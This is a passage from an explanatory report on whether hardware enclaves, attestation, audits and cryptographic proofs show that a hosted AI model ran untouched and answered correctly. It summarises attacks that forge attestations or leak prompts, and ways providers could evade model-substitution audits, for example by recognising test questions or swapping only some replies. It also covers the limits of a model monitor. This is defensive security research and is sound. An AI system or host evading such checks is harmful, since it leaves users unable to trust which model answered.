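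A complete fix would require new hardware. Meanwhile, a provider can install a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the text says. Hornetz and colleagues built one and considered the slowdown acceptable, since running the model takes much longer than tokenizing. However, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *OTRO* that a tuned version of the same defence made users wait 3.1 times as long, on average, for the first piece of a reply. Their own design adds almost no wait for prompts of realistic length, although the host can still see how long a prompt is.

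AMD's chips also leak secrets. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Skyfall, an attack that a team from ETH Zurich and Google used to recover a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine. The team made the test easier by altering the victim's operating system to pause at the right moment. AMD lists a fix dated August 2026, which customers get through their server makers.

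### Forged attestations through physical access

In *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the traffic. The traffic is encrypted, but Intel's server chips encrypt the same data at the same location in the same way every time. From those repetitions, they worked out a secret key that Intel's attestation system relies on. With it they could sign an attestation for any code, and the signature would pass verification as coming from a fully updated Intel machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, while an earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

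The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. They took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. This let them run an unprotected language-model application that still passed NVIDIA's check. On AMD's recent chips, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine. No patch exists for the underlying weakness, and Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption on current chips with an update.

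*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that interferes with memory traffic, whereas the TEE.fail device only observed it. The new device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The chips can't detect this because their memory encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, which means a processor can confirm that data are encrypted but not that they are the latest version. Someone has to visit the machine once, briefly, to install the device, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

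DDRop can interfere with protected machines on both Intel and AMD, but the researchers forged attestations only on Intel TDX. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then signed the false record. TDX's optional, stronger memory-integrity mode stops an attacker from using DDRop to read another customer's memory, but it doesn't stop the forgery. The memory encryption was designed without freshness, so an update probably can't add it.

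### Forged attestations from software alone

AMD's SEV-SNP depends on a table that records who may use each page of memory. A security processor on the chip fills in the table when the server starts. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde showed in *FABRICKED* that malicious start-up firmware could divert those writes, leaving the table without its proper contents while the server still reported a successful start. The host could then read and change a customer's memory and forge attestation reports. This attack is within AMD's threat model, in which the host's firmware and hypervisor are untrusted.

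AMD released fixes for the flaw in November and December 2025, several months before the researchers went public in April. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the updates for four series of its EPYC server processors and gives the minimum firmware version that an attestation should show, so a customer's software can refuse an unpatched machine.

In November 2026, an ETH Zurich team that included some of the Fabricked researchers made public another attack, Mior, which corrupts the same table by a different route. According to The Hacker News, it worked in all 1,000 attempts to read and write a protected machine's memory. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that described a harmless one. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, although it also uses a device in the server, such as a graphics card, which an AI host would have anyway.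 The team tested one chip, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable. AMD lists security firmware dated August and planned to send server makers a platform update in December, with fixes for embedded chips to follow, so many machines are probably still unpatched.

The Hacker News (2026) reported in January on another weakness, StackWarp, which lets a malicious host run its own code inside protected machines on AMD chips from Zen 1 to Zen 5. AMD accepts in *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* that a further reported weakness affects its fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC platforms.

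Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's equivalent mechanism, but gave up because it is proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more about its designs, so researchers can find more of the flaws, and these results don't show that Intel is safer.

### A genuine attestation from the wrong machine

An attestation is only useful if it describes the machine at the other end of the connection. Many services try to ensure this with attested TLS, which adds an attestation to TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections. In a formal analysis, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden used software to search a mathematical model of attested TLS for possible attacks. The team found that an attacker can pass along a genuine attestation from a sound server while the user's data go to a different machine.

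The team examined seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The vulnerable systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Cocos AI. Sardar notes in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the problem. The vendors have acknowledged the attacks, and the public vulnerability register rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

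The attack's difficulty depends on the design. For Cocos AI, the attacker must first obtain the connection's temporary private key, which requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* entry. Meta's design ties the attestation to a random number from the user's device. Slides by Sardar (2026) show how a go-between could forward such a number to a genuine server, which seems much easier than obtaining the key.

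In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, objects to headlines saying that the technology's core trust mechanism is broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. That seems right, and it means that software can in principle fix the problem. Sardar proposes performing attestation after the encrypted connection is in place, but the formal analysis of that proposal is unfinished. In July, Sardar (2026) listed five more vulnerabilities still going through disclosure, three of them rated 9.1.

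| Break | What the attacker gains | Access needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Users' prompts | Host software | A different tokenizer; full fix needs new hardware |
| TEE.fail | Attestation key, other secrets | Physical, plus host software | None for current chips |
| DDRop | Memory access, forged attestation (Intel) | Brief physical visit, plus host software | Optional Intel mode stops some of it |
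| Fabricked | Memory access, forged attestation (AMD) | Host firmware and hypervisor | Firmware, since late 2025 |
| Mior | Memory access, forged attestation (AMD) | Host firmware and hypervisor, plus a device | Firmware, planned to reach server makers in December 2026; embedded chips later |
| Attested TLS relay | A connection diverted to another machine | Network position; for some designs, a stolen key | New protocol under analysis |

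### What each break does to the answer

If a hospital sends patient notes to a protected model and the cloud company uses TDXRay to read one, the patient's privacy can't be restored. The leak doesn't change the note the model receives or the dose it suggests, so a wrong dose would be a separate problem.

A forged attestation leaves the hospital without evidence of which model answered. That evidence consists of a measurement of the code and the hardware's signature on the measurement. The hospital's check of it passes in all three kinds of attack. With TEE.fail, the attacker produces the signature. With DDRop, Fabricked and Mior, the hardware signs a false measurement. In the attested TLS attacks, the measurement and signature can both be genuine while the hospital's software is talking to a different machine.

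A server with a forged attestation might be running the approved model, a cheaper one or one with altered weights. The dose on the screen might still be correct, but the attestation no longer gives the hospital any reason to think the approved model suggested it.

Leaks and forgeries can each lead to the other. In TEE.fail, the leaked secret was a signing key, which made it possible to forge attestations. A forged attestation can also cause a leak, because a key service that accepts it will release the key that decrypts the weights.

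### Do physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD don't dispute the TEE.fail results. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Their position is defensible, since no security product can cover every attack and both companies had published this limit beforehand. Chuang and colleagues agree that vendors designed server enclaves for data centres, where the operator provides physical security.

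But the operator is often the party the customer wants protection from. Cohere's published security model, for example, lists the infrastructure operator as one of the parties with no access to prompts. If a service like that runs on TDX or SEV-SNP, the claim depends on nobody at the operator attaching a $159 device to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, contractors, anyone handling the server in transit, and authorities with the legal power to compel access among those who could do this.

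The guarantee in AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP is narrower and concerns what the hypervisor sees when it tries to read a customer's memory. So the chipmakers' reply is consistent with their technical documents, but it doesn't justify the broader claim, common among companies that sell the hosting, that even the cloud provider can't get at the data. These chips also still don't meet RAND's condition for its two highest security levels, which is that the enclave resist physical attack.

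Vendors partly choose which attacks count as out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different physical attack that AMD patched even though it fell outside the threat model. Besides physical attacks, Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels like the ones in TDXRay, which a hostile host can exploit with software alone.

Some services now check that the hardware sits in a known data centre, or accept only particular processors whose location they have confirmed. This keeps out a hobbyist with a server at home, but the customer must again trust the data centre's staff.

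### Worth having, but built for other attackers

Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, believes in the technology but thinks the industry has oversold it. He points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute and to the messaging service Signal, which uses Intel's older SGX enclaves so that its own servers can't see who is contacting whom. Both offer privacy that would be hard to achieve any other way.

According to Hurst, the trouble is that Intel designed SGX for desktop computers, largely to stop their owners from copying protected films. Each machine had one user, and a successful attack might yield the key to one film. Cloud companies then adopted enclaves for servers that many customers share and whose operator is a potential attacker. TDX and SEV-SNP were designed with the cloud in mind but still share caches and other hardware with the host. Hurst compares this history to banks sending login codes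 by text message, which nobody had designed to resist fraud. Hurst concludes that enclaves are a significant improvement against curious administrators and compromised software, but only a partial defence against a well-resourced attacker who can reach the hardware or exploit side channels.

TDXRay fits this explanation well because it works through a cache that the host and the customer share. Fabricked and Mior fit it less well. They exploit mistakes in SEV-SNP, which AMD designed specifically to resist a malicious host, and AMD could then patch those mistakes.

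The physical attacks partly contradict it. Chuang and colleagues point out that SGX on desktop chips had stronger memory encryption, which protected against tampering and against replaying old data. Intel gave up those protections on servers to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. Few language models would fit in 512 MB, so AI hosting can't go back to the old design. Chuang and colleagues say that providing both protections at the larger scale still needs research.

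## Does proof that a model ran untouched show that its answer is right?

Suppose Intel, AMD and the protocol designers fixed every known flaw, so that a hospital could rely on every signature its software checked. If a model then suggested 50 mg for a patient who needs 5 mg, the hospital could tell from the signature exactly which model had suggested the dose, but not that the dose was wrong.

### What the signature covers

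An ordinary attestation identifies the program in an enclave. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, go further and sign individual answers. Their system runs language models in enclaves so that parties who don't trust each other can ask questions about each other's private documents. Three of its signed statements matter here:

$$\sigma_M = \text{Sign}\big(H(\text{weights}),\, n\big)$$

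$$\sigma_{\text{in}} = \text{Sign}\big(H(x),\, n\big)$$

$$\sigma_{\text{inf}} = \text{Sign}\big(H(\pi,\, \sigma_{\text{in}},\, \sigma_M,\, y),\, n\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $\pi$ is the operator's standing instructions to the model. The person checking supplies $n$, a fresh random number that stops anyone from reusing an old signature. The last statement, which Duddu and He call a proof of inference, links the model, the input and the output. To check it, a user recomputes the hashes of whatever they can see, such as their question and the answer, and compares the remaining hashes with values that the owners have published. Hashing the weights took about a minute at start-up, and hardware attestation then added only 0.07–0.13% to the running time when the system answered questions about a document.

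A hospital that wants to rely on the dose has to reason roughly as follows, with $M$ as the model:

1. The signature verifies for $M$, $x$ and $y$.
2. If the signature verifies, and the hardware and the hashes are sound, then $y = M(x)$.
3. So $y = M(x)$.
4. $M$ is right about $x$.
5. So $y$ is right.

A proof of inference is meant to establish steps 1 to 3. Step 5 also depends on step 4, which doesn't follow from the steps before it.

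A better signature wouldn't show that the dose is right, because the hardware computes the signature from the weights, the instructions, the input, the output, the random number and a secret key, and the right dose isn't one of these. If pharmacologists later discovered that 50 mg had been right for this patient, every hash would stay the same and the signature would still verify.

Signed answers can contradict each other. Duddu and He ran their models with sampling on, so the models pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. (Strictly, step 3 should then read "$y$ is an answer that $M$ gave to $x$".) A hospital could send the same note twice, get answers of 5 mg and then 50 mg, and receive a valid proof of inference for each.

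The enclave could also run a check on the answer and sign the result. Duddu and He do this for privacy. A second model, the monitor, checks each answer for private information, and the enclave signs its verdict. A hospital could have a second model review each dose in the same way, and this might catch many errors. But the signature would only establish that the reviewer approved the dose, so the hospital would then have to assume that the reviewer is right. The privacy monitor already has this problem. It screens only for the names, places and dates that a separate tool lists, so it doesn't screen for any that the tool misses. Duddu and He therefore describe their leakage figures as a lower bound.

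### What the designers themselves claim

Most customers use hosted models that offer no enclave. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes giving them a record that links a customer's request to the reply. The provider or another trusted issuer signs it, so the customer can detect whether a go-between altered the request or the reply, or cut the reply short. Guan says the record does not prove that the reply is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions, or that a particular set of weights produced the text. If the issuer is dishonest, the signature shows only that the issuer signed the record.

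| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| The issuer vouches that $y$ was the reply to $x$ | An AEX signature |
| $M$ produced $y$ from $x$ | A proof of inference, and hardware that nobody has broken |
| $y$ is right | The line above plus evidence that $M$ is right about $x$, or a separate check of $y$ |

Vendors are less explicit. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists what its protected containers cover and what they don't, and neither list includes the correctness of answers. The second list includes vulnerabilities in the application, but a model can give a wrong dose without any software bug. The page opens with a summary written by one of NVIDIA's models, followed by the advice "Verify important information." Readers would need that advice just as much if the model had written the summary inside an enclave.

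### Secure and right, in every combination

Duddu and He's experiments supply cases for three of the four combinations of secure or not and right or not.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | The hardened Gemma-2-9b in an enclave, on 67.6% of test questions | The same model in the same enclave, on the other 32.4% |
| **Not secure** | Gemma-2-9b before hardening, on 72.0% of test questions | An unofficial service that passes off a weaker model as a well-known one |

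Gemma-2-9b is a small open model from Google. Before hardening, it leaked private text in every test with queries designed to extract it, even though it was running in an enclave. Duddu and He retrained it to resist such queries, then added the monitor and a second model to rewrite any answer the monitor flags. Verbatim leaks fell to about 1%, but the model's score on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense also fell, from 72.0% to 67.6%. Scores for the two other models they tested fell by 5.3 and 0.6 percentage points.

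The retraining and rewriting caused that loss, not the enclave, and Duddu and He expect that others can improve the trade-off. They chose small models so that everything would fit on one GPU. A leading model would score much higher, but the enclave would not add to its score.

The bottom-right case comes from an audit that Guan cites, in which Zhang and colleagues examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer official models. They identified 17 such services, which appear in 187 research papers. Nearly 46% of the endpoints they evaluated failed a test of the model's identity, and performance diverged from the official model's by up to 47%. A customer of such a service may get a wrong answer where the official model would have given a right one.

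These cases show that neither property implies the other. The two are probably still related in practice, since someone who can change a model's answers will often want to make some of them worse. How much an integrity guarantee improves the answers depends on how common tampering is and how much harm it does.

### What ending all tampering would achieve

Let $T$ mean that someone tampered with the computation and $W$ that the answer is wrong. Then

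$$P(W) = P(T)\,P(W \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(W \mid \text{not } T)$$

The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose tampering affects one answer in 1,000 and always makes it wrong, and that the untouched model is wrong 8% of the time:

$$P(W) = 0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.08 \approx 0.0809$$

If the hospital ended all tampering, its error rate would fall from about 8.09% to 8%. At 10,000 notes a day, it would get about 800 wrong answers instead of 809. Only about one in 81 of its current wrong answers comes from tampering.

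However, errors don't all cost the same. The model's own mistakes fall on patients more or less at random, and many will be small, or odd enough for a nurse to notice. An attacker can choose the patient and pick a dose that is both plausible and lethal. If a tampered answer costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary error, the expected loss per answer, counting an ordinary error as 1, is

$$0.001 \times 1000 + 0.999 \times 0.08 \times 1 \approx 1.08$$

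Ending all tampering reduces this to 0.08, a fall of about 93%. Halving the model's own errors would have almost the opposite effects:

| Step | Wrong answers | Expected loss, all errors cost 1 | Expected loss, a tampered answer costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09% | 0.081 | 1.080 |
| End all tampering | 8.00% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Halve the model's own errors | 4.10% | 0.041 | 1.040 |

With these error rates, ending tampering halves the expected loss once a tampered answer does about 80 times as much harm as an ordinary error. So people who disagree about whether to spend on security or accuracy may disagree because they assume different ratios of harm, which neither an attestation nor an accuracy test measures.

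The calculation is crude. It treats tampering as a steady random event, but an attacker might do nothing for years and then alter every dose on one night. It assumes that every tampered answer is wrong, but a careful attacker would leave most answers alone to avoid notice. It also assumes that the hospital's defence is perfect, which is hard to believe given that Intel's and AMD's enclaves have been broken. $T$ excludes poisoned training data, so any errors from that are part of the 8%.

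### The case for putting security first

Some security researchers would say this understates the importance of integrity. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) argues that security is a precondition for any effective safety measure, and proposes hardening the data, the model and the pipeline before adding safety mechanisms. The paper is an argument and a survey, with no measurements of its own, and Tallam is affiliated with a security company as well as the University of California, Berkeley. But there is a good argument for a version of this view, based on what a test can show.

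Suppose the 8% came from a trial in which the hospital ran the model on 1,000 old notes and pharmacists found 80 wrong doses. That figure applies to today's dose only if the same model is still running. If an intruder swapped the weights last night, the new error rate could be anything. A larger trial wouldn't help, because it too would have come before the swap. Rerunning some known notes every morning would probably catch a crude swap, but it would miss an attacker who altered the answers for only one patient.

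So an integrity check lets the hospital apply an old test result to a new answer, provided that today's notes resemble the ones in the trial. The same goes for a developer's published benchmark scores or an outside auditor's report. Each describes a particular model, so it is of little use to a reader who doesn't know whether that model is answering.

This makes integrity necessary for some kinds of evidence, but not all. A pharmacist who looks up the drug, the patient's weight and their kidney function can find the error in the 50 mg dose without knowing what happened on the server. A hospital also doesn't always need a cryptographic proof of integrity. It might run the model on its own locked-down machine and have fairly good reason to think that nobody has tampered with it, though it would have a harder time convincing an outsider.

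Integrity is not enough for trust, because an untouched model's past record carries over whether it is good or bad. If the pharmacists had found 400 wrong doses in the trial, the same proof would give the hospital good reason to expect about 40% of today's doses to be wrong.

Tallam doesn't claim that security is sufficient, and gives safety its own phase. Tallam also defines security broadly enough to include poisoned training data and inputs crafted to fool a model, both of which directly affect whether answers are right. Calling security a "prerequisite" is easier to defend in that sense than if security meant only enclaves and encryption. But "security first" still seems too strong as an order of work. A hospital whose model gets 40% of doses wrong should find that out before paying to harden the servers, because it may decide not to use the model.

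### The padlock

The browser padlock is a precedent for showing the public a sign of technical security. From the 1990s, browsers displayed it beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. It meant that nobody between the browser and the site could read or alter the traffic, but it didn't show whether the site's owner was honest.

Many people thought the padlock in their web browser meant more than a secure connection. *It builds trust with the customers*, published in 2022 by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google, reports a survey of 1,880 American Chrome users. Only 11% took the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other things, and 30% didn't mention the connection but expected some other protection, such as from fake sites.

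The survey also showed people an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon, chosen at random. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably go ahead with their order, compared with 53% with the settings icon and 50% with no icon. Among people who mentioned the padlock unprompted, 88% of those who misunderstood it thought the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

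People's survey answers may not match their behavior. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues caution that a question about trust may make people think about the icon more than they normally would, and fewer than half of those who saw the padlock mentioned it. They cite an earlier simulated online banking experiment in which every participant entered a password even after the researchers had removed the padlock. But they also cite a study by Ma and colleagues in which more people clicked on phishing links, or entered passwords on phishing sites (which imitate real sites to steal passwords or card details), when the signs of HTTPS were present. The size of the padlock's effect on behavior is therefore uncertain, but the misunderstanding is well documented.

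Criminals also got padlocks for their sites. A site needs a certificate to use HTTPS, and anyone who controls a web address can get one free. CircleID's *Half of Phishing Sites in the Wild Have SSL Certificates* (2018) reports that the security company PhishLabs found certificates on 25% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017 and 49% a year later. PhishLabs' *More Than Half of Phishing Sites Use HTTPS* gives a figure of 58% for early 2019, and by early 2021 the company was finding certificates in 82.7% of phishing attacks.

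The newest figures come from Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026), in *PhiShark2026*, who scanned live phishing pages between April and August 2026. They collected data from the encrypted connection in 95.4% of 33,387 phishing scans and 98.6% of scans of ordinary sites. They didn't report how many of the certificates a browser would have accepted, so the share with a working padlock may be lower. In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) found certificates for only 270 of 762 phishing domains in Denmark. But they used a stored database that they knew was incomplete, and it also lacked certificates for more than half of the ordinary, little-visited Danish domains in their sample.

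If the 2026 scans are a fair guide to padlocks, seeing one multiplies the odds that a site is a phishing site by $0.954 / 0.986$, or about 0.97, so it is almost no evidence either way. The padlock was probably better evidence when few criminals had certificates, because it then happened to go along with honesty. Attestation may be similar today. The companies that offer it are likely to be more careful than average, so for now it could be a weak sign of a well-tested model, but it would stop being one once every provider offered it.

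In 2023, Google replaced Chrome's padlock icon with a neutral settings icon. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explains that over 95% of pages in Chrome on Windows loaded over HTTPS by then, that nearly all phishing sites used it too, and that users kept misreading the padlock even after a 2016 redesign. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted sites as insecure. The FBI had already advised in 2019, "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon", as quoted in iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

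An AI provider could copy Chrome's approach by warning users when an attestation fails and displaying nothing when it succeeds. A "runs in a secure enclave" badge may not mislead people as the padlock did, because the padlock studies concern shops and banks, and people may judge a chatbot's answers differently. To test this, researchers could show people identical answers with and without the badge and ask how likely each answer is to be right. With the invented hospital figures, a perfect guarantee against tampering should raise that estimate from 91.91% to 92%, so a rise of more than about a tenth of a percentage point would be a mistake.

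## Is the model that answers the one the provider promised?

A hospital's old trial is no longer good evidence about today's doses if the provider has since switched to a cheaper model, compressed the old one or deployed faulty code. Each of these changes is a failure of computational integrity, but nobody at the hospital sees an intrusion, and staff at most notice worse answers.

### Why a provider might switch models

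The obvious motive for substituting a different model is to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could sell access to the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but answer with the 70-billion-weight version. The provider could also serve a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights need and often makes the model faster, while the customer still pays full price. Some switches are more innocent, such as sending overflow traffic to a less busy version of the model.

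*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists subtler ways for a provider to save money: skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, lowering the model's reasoning effort, and returning a stored answer to a similar earlier question. A stored answer could be especially dangerous at the hospital, where two notes may differ only in the patient's kidney function.

The clearest evidence that customers get the wrong model is still an audit of shadow APIs, which resell access to models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started from papers at two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 of which used such a reseller. Of the 24 endpoints tested (an endpoint is one model at one service), nearly half failed an identity test, and another three deviated substantially from the official version.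 The audit also tested three popular resellers closely. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

A low score doesn't prove a swap, since an unstable service could also lower the score. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only where the answers match a specific other model, and they treat even a match as support, not proof. Their results don't carry over to the large cloud companies. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resellers in the study, and four of the 17 have since closed.

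### Comparing the text with a known copy

Most customers see only text, so auditors have tried to identify models from text alone. The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues did this 500 times per model and learned at most the model's family and developer. The models answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also defeat the method by adding a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA".

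Benchmark scores are not much better at exposing a compressed model, because compression preserves most of its abilities. Suppose a model scores 84% on 1,000 questions and compression lowers that by one percentage point. Chance moves a score on that many questions by about 1.2 points, so the auditor couldn't tell the difference. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the model it promised.

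Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style also fail to detect compression. Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell the original versions of four models from the compressed ones, using 10,000 samples from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time.

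A more careful approach is Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how far apart the two collections are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the provider, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the trusted copy, and $k$ counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. If both collections come from the same model, replies resemble each other as much across the collections as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To test whether a large distance could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two collections many times, recomputes the distance each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the original.

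Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that the 2024 test flagged public endpoints that differed from the published weights. But the test is weak at detecting compression. Cai and colleagues set the false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging an honest provider, at 5%. For smaller models, they found that the test's power, the chance of flagging a provider that really is substituting, stayed below 20% even when every reply came from the compressed copy. It was usually near 5%, so the test flagged substituting providers about as often as honest ones.

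Zhu and colleagues designed their own test to use ordinary prompts, so that a provider can't easily spot an audit. It works like this:

1. The auditor sends each prompt to the provider once and to a trusted copy many times, say 100.
2. The auditor scores every reply by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to fall.
3. The auditor finds where the provider's reply ranks among the 100. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its rank is 0.73.
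4. After many prompts, the auditor checks whether the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the models are the same.

This test had more statistical power than the 2024 one, for the same number of requests, in experiments where the model was compressed, given harmful hidden instructions, retrained or replaced. Zhu and colleagues also tried it on five models across three commercial services, and its results mostly agreed with those of other tests. That agreement is encouraging, but nobody outside a company knows whether its live service is running the promised model.

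### When only some answers come from the cheaper model

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using a different model for only some requests. Honest providers can also return different outputs from the same model, because each chooses its own settings for randomness, repetition and default instructions, often without documenting them, and an auditor who ignores these differences will wrongly accuse honest providers of substitution.

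*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses the fact that a provider's settings tend to shift all its replies together, whereas occasional substitution leaves a few odd ones. The auditor scores each reply under the advertised model:

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

For token $t$, $s_t$ measures how unlikely the token is under the model, $H_t$ is the expected value of that measure, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. $T$ is the temperature, which controls randomness. The auditor picks the single $T$ that brings the batch's scores closest to balancing out at zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts from honest configurations.

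TokenRhythm tested this on 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers simulated cheating by mixing in real replies from other models. The table gives the results for 200 requests to a service advertising Qwen3.8-27B, an open Chinese model, with the provider's default settings.

| Substitute | Power, 5% of replies substituted | 10% | 25% |
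|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The bottom two rows show the same model on different hosts, so whether the audit works can depend on the host's settings. In the bottom row, doubling the number of requests didn't help at all. A quiet return to last year's release is also one of the more likely substitutions.

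In a more controlled version of the experiment, the 2024 test and the rank test both had zero power against 10% substitution. The comparison is somewhat harsh on them, because TokenRhythm's team used its own adaptations of both tests, calibrated to tolerate a wide range of settings an honest provider might use, whereas Zhu and colleagues assumed the auditor knows the settings. The result still matters because auditors often don't know them in practice.

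*API-TAIL* also counts an endpoint that runs at 8-bit precision as honest. This is fair to providers, many of which openly compress their models, but a hospital that tested the 16-bit model would get no warning that it was now using the 8-bit one. The audit costs under $0.16 and takes a few minutes on one GPU.

Tests of this kind also need a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Qwen or Gemma, but nobody outside the developer has a copy of Claude or GPT. Zhang and colleagues instead used the official service as the reference, which can reveal a substitution by a reseller but not one by the developer.

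### Fingerprints from inside the model

If the provider cooperates, it can send evidence from inside the computation. TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, uses the numbers in the model's last layer just before it chooses each token. For every 32 tokens, the provider packs the largest of these numbers into 258 bytes and sends them with the reply. A checker runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model in one pass and compares the numbers, allowing for small differences between chips.

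*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checker needs the weights, a capable GPU and the whole prompt. That suits an auditor of open models, but not a hospital using a closed one. When the checker has all three, comparing fingerprints can reveal much finer differences than comparing text. Song reports that DiFR, a related method, separates 4-bit copies from originals almost perfectly.

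Other designs try to spare the checker from rerunning the model. The provider commits to the model's internal numbers by sending a short code that it can't later match to different numbers. The checker then asks to see a few of them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the checker starts from one number in the output, confirms that it follows from the numbers in the layer below, picks one of those at random, and repeats until it reaches the input. Committing takes milliseconds. The method is only guaranteed to catch models that behave very differently from the promised one, so it could miss a lightly compressed copy. The numbers the provider reveals also give away some information about the model.

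Baser and colleagues check selected layers and report that their scheme adds 0.97% to the provider's running time on Llama 2. One of their examples is a hospital workstation checking a medical model in the cloud. They caution that a successful check on a commitment doesn't establish where the numbers came from, and the chance of missing a wrong answer depends on which layers the checker picks.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their price

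A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the weights. Part of the idea is quite simple. Suppose a provider claims that $Y = WX$, where $W$ and $X$ are large tables of numbers. A checker can avoid redoing the multiplication by picking a random list of numbers $r$ and testing whether

$$W(Xr) = Yr$$

This takes far less work. The two sides always match if $Y$ is right and almost certainly differ if even one entry is wrong. Real systems apply related random tests to the whole model and use cryptography so the checker never needs to see $W$.

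The most advanced public example for a very large model is FlashProve, which Anthropic released as a research prototype on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main figures for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights:

1. The provider spends about 39 minutes computing a commitment to the weights, which then serves roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads it once (6.5 MB).
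2. The provider generates a proof for each request, at about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 MB.
3. The customer checks the proof in about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, with no GPU and no access to the weights.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

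| System | Model | Proving cost relative to running the model | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
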